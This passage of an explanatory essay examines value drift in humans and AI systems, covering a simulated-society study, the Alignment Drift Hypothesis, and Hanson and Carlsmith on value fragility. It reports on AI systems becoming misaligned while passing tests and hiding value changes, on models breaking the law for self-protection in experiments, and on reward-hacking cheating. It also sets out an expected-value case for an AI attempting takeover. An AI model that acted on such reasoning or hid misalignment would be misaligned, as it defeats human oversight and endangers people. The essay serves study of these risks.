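| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Very few characters drifted, but under the strict criterion most had never expressed their assigned values. A character that never sounded traditional, for example, had no traditional values to lose. The models may have followed their own habits throughout, in which case the low drift rates reflect the models rather than the characters. In a smaller test, GPT-4o matched the assigned values 71 per cent of the time when the researchers left out details such as age, country and religion.

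The measure probably also understates drift, because the researchers compared each character's first two conversations with a history of about six that included those two.

The society as a whole changed much more than its members seemed to. In the Gemma simulation, the share of characters with balanced positions on both scales fell from 19.8 to 6.6 per cent, while the share with traditional and survival values rose from 10.3 to 39.2 per cent. Atif and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations can distort a population's values even when few individuals drift. But the starting figures are the values the researchers assigned, and most characters departed from those in their first two conversations, so much of the change probably happened before the characters could influence one another much.

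### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

None of these experiments shows what would happen to an AI system that kept being modified for years, whether by people or by itself. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a pessimistic answer they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with the same imperfect tests.

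One argument that AI systems tend to drift out of alignment borrows from the physics of entropy. A warm pot in a cold room cools down because heat has many more ways to spread through the room than to stay in the pot. Similarly, a system has many more ways to be misaligned than aligned, so random changes to its parameters or memory will probably make it less aligned. Developers can counter this drift by selecting for alignment, as a burner can keep the pot warm until the fuel runs out. But selection may also lose its effect, because the harder developers train a model to do well on one test, the less its score predicts how it will behave elsewhere.

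Clymer and colleagues object that this argument is suspiciously general. A misaligned system that passes every test is in an unusual state too, since most random changes would presumably make it fail one. By the same reasoning, it should drift away from hidden misalignment. The hypothesis needs some reason to expect drift in one direction rather than the other, and they suggest three claims that would together provide one:

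1. Among systems that perform equally well, far more are secretly misaligned than aligned.
2. Small modifications can lead from an aligned system to a misaligned one without making it perform worse along the way.
3. After enough modifications, a system will probably end up in the larger group, wherever it started.

As far as they know, nobody has tested any of these claims.

Even if the hypothesis is true, drift might be slow. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, 10,000 agents start out aligned. Each has its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step and a trait that determines whether the developers would notice. After each step, the simulation replaces the detectable misaligned agents with aligned ones whose traits come from the current population.

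Agents that drift quickly tend to disappear early, so the rest are more stable. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents would take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps most would take more than 20. If the typical time to drift at step t is about t steps, roughly 1/t of the aligned agents drift at that step. Between steps t₁ and t₂ this adds up to about

1/t₁ + … + 1/t₂ ≈ ln(t₂ / t₁)

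where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss therefore depends on the ratio between the two steps, and each doubling of the number of steps costs about the same.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the population becomes misaligned without anyone noticing between steps 10 and 20, about 5 per cent more between steps 20 and 40, and another 5 per cent between steps 40 and 80. If this pattern continued, half the population would be misaligned by about step 10,000. If drift had instead continued at its original pace of 5 per cent every ten steps, half would be misaligned by step 110. The population becomes more stable during the simulation because the unstable agents leave it, even though no individual agent becomes more stable.

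This protection depends on the starting population. When few agents had a very low chance of drifting, more misalignment built up before the pace slowed. The simulation also assumes that stability is a lasting trait that replacements inherit. If an agent's chance of drifting depended mainly on its current task, removing the agents that drifted wouldn't leave a more stable population.

A second simulation represents training rather than the removal of agents. Small random pushes away from alignment accumulated because training also made the test for misalignment less accurate. But if making the test less accurate also reduced the model's performance enough, the model stayed aligned.

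Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current AI agents. Some evidence points towards drift. Agents have departed from their goals during long tasks, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers didn't train it to be honest or harmless, produced mostly benign reasoning. They also observe that most misalignment so far resembles a character from the training text or behaviour that training rewarded, rather than a goal the model acquired by accident. Emergent misalignment and the cheating at Anthropic both fit this pattern.

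The researchers also ran their own small experiment. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged misconduct, then tested whether the models would break the law to protect themselves or gain power. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict and the researchers couldn't explain.

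Clymer and colleagues' conclusion may not hold for later systems. They expect future agents to go through more training and build up longer memories, which would give their values more chances to change, and more capable agents may be better at hiding such changes. But AI systems could also do more of the work of detecting and correcting drift. Clymer and colleagues also note that some of their friends have kept roughly the same values for a decade. The panel studies mostly show similar stability in human values over periods that short, but an AI system might go through as many modifications in a month as a person does in a lifetime.

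## Is value change in new minds different from value change in our descendants?

Every generation hands the world on to people whose values differ from its own. Robin Hanson thinks most fear of AI is really a fear of this ordinary process, which people notice now because chatbots have given them an unusually vivid glimpse of the future. He starts from three assumptions:

1. Culture can give humans a very wide range of values.
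2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will rise more than fiftyfold within about a century.

If all three are true, a culture could soon change as much in six months as it now does in a generation. A woman who lived another forty years at that pace would see what would now be two thousand years of change. Within her lifetime, her descendants could develop values that seem alien to her and gain far more power than she has. Hanson hopes these descendants would let older people retire on their investments, but he admits nobody can count on this.

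Hanson says the AI disaster that people fear most, in which a single system suddenly improves itself and kills everyone, differs from this future in three ways. The change is faster, to a degree he finds implausible. One system takes over instead of a whole world of them, so it is less likely to respect anyone's property. And our successors are machines rather than children, which he doubts can matter so much. Carlsmith reads this as a charge of favouritism. People fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more murderous and to want a more worthless future, and if they are wrong about both, they are just favouring their own kind.

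Hanson's link between technology and values has some support. On the EA Forum, bgarfinkel guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society in the year 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did. But if the economy grew fifty times faster, people wouldn't die and have children fifty times faster, so nearly all of the acceleration in value change would have to come from living people changing their minds. In Hong Kong, the share of people who consider responsibility important in children rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year. At fifty times that speed, it would go from zero to 100% in fifteen months. Humans could hardly change their values that fast on every subject for decades, unless they lived much faster than we do, perhaps as copied brains running on computers. So the speed Hanson expects may require new kinds of mind.

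### Carlsmith's case for more steering

Hanson expects companies to design AI systems that think and act roughly like people, so that they fit into jobs people now do. He also expects laws and customs to restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AIs will fit into the economy to claiming that they will have values like ours. For example, an accountant who is honest only because he fears prison does the same work as one who cares about honesty, but only until he can steal without getting caught.

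Legal restraints may also fail when people need them most. Courts and police can restrain a violent man because the rest of society is stronger than he is. If AI systems ran most of the armies, factories and communications, laws that protect humans would work only as long as enough of those systems upheld them.

Carlsmith takes Hanson's claim about human descendants more seriously, and grants for the sake of argument that human values would drift until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even on reflection. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer it more, whether our successors were humans or machines. So the argument could show that we worry too little about our descendants rather than too much about AI.

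People can steer the future without fixing today's values for ever, by leaving room for changes they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith also denies that such steering is brainwashing. If someone diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that would create another with different values, they haven't tampered with the first person's mind. He adds that training an existing AI model is less like the boulder case and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

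As bgarfinkel points out, nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states and slavery would follow. As long as societies compete strongly or drift at random, no generation chooses its future. bgarfinkel therefore thinks "losing control" to AI needs a more exact meaning. It could mean that even the most powerful people have unusually little influence over their own lives, that future people are unusually dissatisfied, or that humanity misses a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. Any of these could happen even if every AI system did roughly what its users wanted.

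### Value fragility

Hanson doesn't usually say how different our successors' values would have to be before he would object. Some writers on AI think even a slight difference could be disastrous. Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them with extreme power.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky, whose examples remove one thing from human values and keep the rest. A powerful agent that never got bored might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated for ever. If it didn't care about contact with reality, it might put everyone in machines that gave them pleasant illusions. If it didn't care about consciousness, it might build a busy, flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything. According to Carlsmith, the researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are very particular kinds of slight difference.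 Someone who minded boredom a little less than we do might build a future we would like.

The supposed mechanism is that two sets of values can lead to similar ratings of familiar options but different ratings of extreme ones. Suppose a woman rates each of four options out of ten, and so does a successor who has lost her dislike of repetition.

| Option | Original values | Altered values |
|---|---|---|
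| An evening with a book | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Dinner with friends | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| A year of travel | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| One perfect hour, repeated for ever | 0 | 10 |

While only the first three options are possible, both would choose travel, and an observer might think they had the same values. Once the fourth becomes possible, the successor chooses it without any change in her values, and the result falls from 8 to 0 by the original values.

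Carlsmith quotes an example from Scott Alexander about whole moral systems. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with religious believers that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But Alexander suggests that if each group took its principles to the limit, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might spend eternity singing praises inside giant jewelled cubes.

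### When small differences stay small

Slight differences in values can't have such effects if they stay slight for every possible option. Let U(x) be the score that the original values give an option x, and V(x) the score that the altered values give it. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than ε, whatever the option. If a is the best option by the original values and b is the best by the altered ones, then

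U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the original and altered scores always differ by at most ε. The middle step holds because b scores at least as high as a under the altered values. So someone with unlimited power who acts entirely on the altered values loses at most 2ε as measured by the original values.

The same reasoning covers a series of steps. If each step changes any option's score by at most ε, then after n steps no score has moved by more than nε, and the loss is at most 2nε. On a scale where the best option scores 100 and the worst 0, steps of 1 point could lead to a loss of 2 points after one step and 20 after ten. After fifty steps the limit is 100, so it no longer guarantees anything. If something pulled the values back so that every score stayed within 1 point of where it started, the loss would never exceed 2 points.

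Random steps give less protection than one might expect, because a powerful agent searches for the options that score highest under its current values, and so tends to pick ones whose scores have risen by chance. After 100 random steps of 1 point, a typical option's score has moved by about 10 points. If the scores of a million options all moved independently, the largest rise would probably be close to 50 points.

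In the table above, the two scores for each of the first three options differ by at most 0.3, so choosing among them could lose at most 0.6. The fourth option breaks the assumption because its scores differ by 10. The danger therefore comes from unfamiliar cases in which the two sets of values are no longer close. Testing an agent on thousands of familiar choices can't rule out this danger, because the test doesn't include those cases.

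Even occasional large differences needn't be disastrous. Suppose that, across all options, scores by the original and altered values follow normal curves and have a correlation of 0.9. The best of a billion options by the altered values would be about six standard deviations above average. That option would typically still be about 5.4 standard deviations above average by the original values. Searching more options would find even better ones by both sets of values. For fragility to hold, the correlation has to break down among the extreme options.

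If the correlation breaks down completely, the agent's favourite option is no better than a random one by the original values. That would be a terrible result, because most arrangements of matter contain nothing that people care about. Writers on AI call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Carlsmith considers the argument far from conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation would break down. An agent that looked only a little beyond familiar options might never reach that point.

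### Fragility between humans

This argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless repetition or pleasant illusions, so Yudkowsky's examples imply that they would ruin the future if they controlled it. Classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, may read the same blogs and give to the same charities as negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

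The argument applies even to a person's own future self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might permanently change her values a little. If any difference in values is fatal, she can trust no one with unlimited power except herself as she is at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But he thinks that some assumptions behind Yudkowsky's account of AI risk lead towards it by default, and he finds those assumptions questionable. If the conclusion were right, the slow change found in the panel studies would offer little comfort, because even a small change would be fatal.

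MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, makes a related claim about futures in which humans avoid extinction and AI takeover. He puts the chance of avoiding such catastrophes this century at over 80 per cent, but expects the future after that to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. If we take exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing the remaining risk of catastrophe would add

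0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent

of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

or 36 times as much. These figures are MacAskill's own guesses. If they are anywhere near right, ordinary human choices could waste far more value than most people imagine, without any machine taking over.

### Replies to fragility

One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended properly. He cites Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects false beliefs, since a bridge built on bad physics falls down, but nothing comparable corrects values. Yudkowsky makes this point about AIs, but it seems to apply to humans as well. If the order in which a person hears arguments can determine which values she ends up with, two people who start out alike may end up with very different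 values.

Humans might reach a good future even if few possible futures are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The analogy works only if enough people aim at the same thing or can at least compromise. Forethought thinks a mostly great future is unlikely if nobody aims at what is good overall.

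Another reply is that many people care about how things go by other people's values. A man who wants his neighbours to live as they choose wouldn't force his own idea of perfection on them, even if he could. But a little concern may not be enough to make him share. Suppose he controls all resources and gives his neighbours' values a tenth as much weight as his own. If every extra unit is as useful as the last, he keeps everything, because each unit does more good by his standards when he spends it on his own aims. He shares if returns diminish. For example, if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, he gives his neighbours one eleventh, or about 9 per cent.

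A share of that size could be plenty for people whose wants are limited. Someone who wants health, good company and interesting work could get nearly all of that from a tiny part of a galaxy. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* contrasts such bounded values with unbounded ones, such as a form of utilitarianism on which adding happy people always makes the world better. On the simplest version of that view, half the resources bring only half the value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers both kinds and finds that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by their standards. But a future can be far from the best and still be good enough that nobody would fight over it. Carlsmith also asks whether engineers could give AI systems values that are as easy to satisfy.

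Sharing the future with AIs could make them less likely to seize power. Suppose an AI rates a future it controls at 100 and a failed attempt to take control at 0. If it rates a future that humans control at 5, trying is worthwhile by its own values whenever the chance of success is above 5 per cent. If humans can credibly promise it a future that it rates at 60, the chance has to be above 60 per cent. The fragility of value applies to AIs too, so an AI with slightly different values might find our ideal future as worthless as we would find its ideal future.

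Divided power may protect people more reliably than similar values do. As Carlsmith observes, people have never all wanted the same things, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections keep any one of them from ruling everyone. We have never had to find out what most of our neighbours would do with unlimited power. But dividing power among many AIs wouldn't help much if none of them cared about humans. If some AIs wanted only to make staples and others only drawing pins, the world would be more varied than if they all made staples, but people might have no place in it either way.

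A reader of Carlsmith's essay disputes that adding powerful agents with different values is generally bad for us. He argues that the same reasoning would make population growth bad for everyone already alive, because it reduces each person's share of power, and he doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. His argument seems right for newcomers who trade with us and need us. It is less reassuring about AIs that could do everything people do, since people would then have little to offer them.

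### Children and newly trained models

If values are fragile, both our children and our machines are dangerous with unlimited power. But they differ in how far from us they start, how much they can change, and how well we can correct them. Some of these differences come from the speed at which AI changes, and would disappear if humans changed just as fast. Others come from how each kind of mind arises, and would remain even if AI developed slowly.

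| | A generation of children | A newly trained model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | close to their parents | close to human writing, with unknown motives | origin |
| Size of step | human nature sets limits | can be large after brief training | origin |
| Time for correction | decades | perhaps months | speed |
| Shared biology and upbringing | both | no shared biology, and training instead of childhood | origin |
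| Number of copies | one of each person | as many as the hardware can run | origin |
| Power | grows over decades | could grow within a few years | mostly speed |

Children start out similar to their parents in ways that most surveys don't measure. The youngest people in the Dutch panel valued excitement far more than the oldest did, but presumably nearly everyone in both groups disliked pain and wanted friends. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* makes a similar point by listing things people enjoy across cultures, such as music, good food and the sound of a child laughing. A language model can write about all of these because it learned from people who enjoyed them, but nobody knows whether it cares about any of them. Releasing new models far less often would not narrow this gap.

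The size of each step in value change also depends on a mind's origin. Parents can teach a child a new religion, but they can't remove her fear of falling or make her indifferent to company. Brief training, by contrast, can shift a model's stated opinions even on subjects the training never mentions. Developers can also deliberately keep each step small and test the model after it, which is harder for parents to do with a child.

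The time available to correct a bad change in values depends mostly on how fast new minds replace old ones. At 2 per cent turnover a year, only a fifth of a country's adults are new after ten years, and the other four fifths can still argue with them, outvote them or learn from them. A company, by contrast, can move all its customers to a new AI model overnight. If a fault goes unnoticed for two years and each model trains its successor after six months, four more generations may have inherited it. Unlike parents, developers can keep the old model and return to it, but this helps only if they notice the fault while they still control the system.

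Biology is probably the most lasting difference between new minds and our descendants. Hanson thinks humans can already acquire almost any values through culture, while AIs will at first take on roles close to ours. bgarfinkel replies that human biology strongly favours some values over others, and that AI systems needn't have the same biases. That makes AI a natural focus for anyone who worries about successors with very different and bad values. When Bayesian learners each learn from the one before, what they learn ends up reflecting the assumptions each learner brings, and each generation of human children brings broadly human ones. If AIs teach one another for long enough, what they learn may reflect assumptions that nobody chose.

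Raising an AI like a child might not solve this. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that most children turn out fairly well because the brain's structure and growth limit what they can learn from their upbringing. The same upbringing could produce something quite different in a mind without a similar structure. Another reader answers that language models already learn well by imitating people, and that their imitation will stay tied to human values as long as humans remain a large part of the economy. This tie would weaken if later models learned mainly from earlier models' work.

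Copying makes errors more uniform. If a million people each misjudge the importance of privacy by about 1 point, in independent directions, their average is off by only about 0.001 points. A million copies of one model would all make the same 1-point error, so their average would be off by the full point. But a tester who finds the error in one copy has found it in all of them. Children vary without anyone having to plan it, and some will notice what others miss.

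Copies with the same values might not act together. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on Hanson points out that clever people don't join forces against everyone else, although they could probably win if they did. An AI planning violence would have to tell other AIs, any of which might report it. Another reader replies that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side. If they aren't, the outcome for humans could be much the same whether or not the AIs form a single group. The million copies in the example don't need to coordinate to erode privacy, since each only has to give slightly bad advice.

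Children also begin with no power. They depend on adults for years, take junior jobs under older people, and usually grow fond of the parents they later replace. An AI system, by contrast, could run a large part of an economy soon after its training ends. Human origins wouldn't be enough to make such a rapid gain in power safe. If a group of enhanced humans took over most armies and companies within five years, everyone else would also have to hope that the group was kind.

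Two imaginary cases separate the effect of speed from the effect of origin. In the first, companies copy human brains onto computers and run them at fifty times the normal speed, so a generation's worth of experience takes six months. These minds start out similar to us and share much of our biology, but older people have almost no time to correct them. In the second, engineers build AI models with unfamiliar motives but replace them only every twenty-five years, and humans keep the power to switch them off. The second case seems safer, at least at first, because people would have time to find out what the models wanted and refuse to build more. The slow pace would help much less if people gave up the power to refuse.

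This suggests that getting the values of the first advanced AIs right wouldn't be enough. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that even AIs as close to us as other humans could drift away, or build successors that did, and that we should avoid large changes until we can judge which ones are desirable. Hanson fears that such caution would produce a quiet civilisation that doesn't reach other stars in the next billion years. The reader agrees that permanent stagnation would be a serious loss, but thinks a billion years leaves us time to spend more than the next ten years working out which changes we want.
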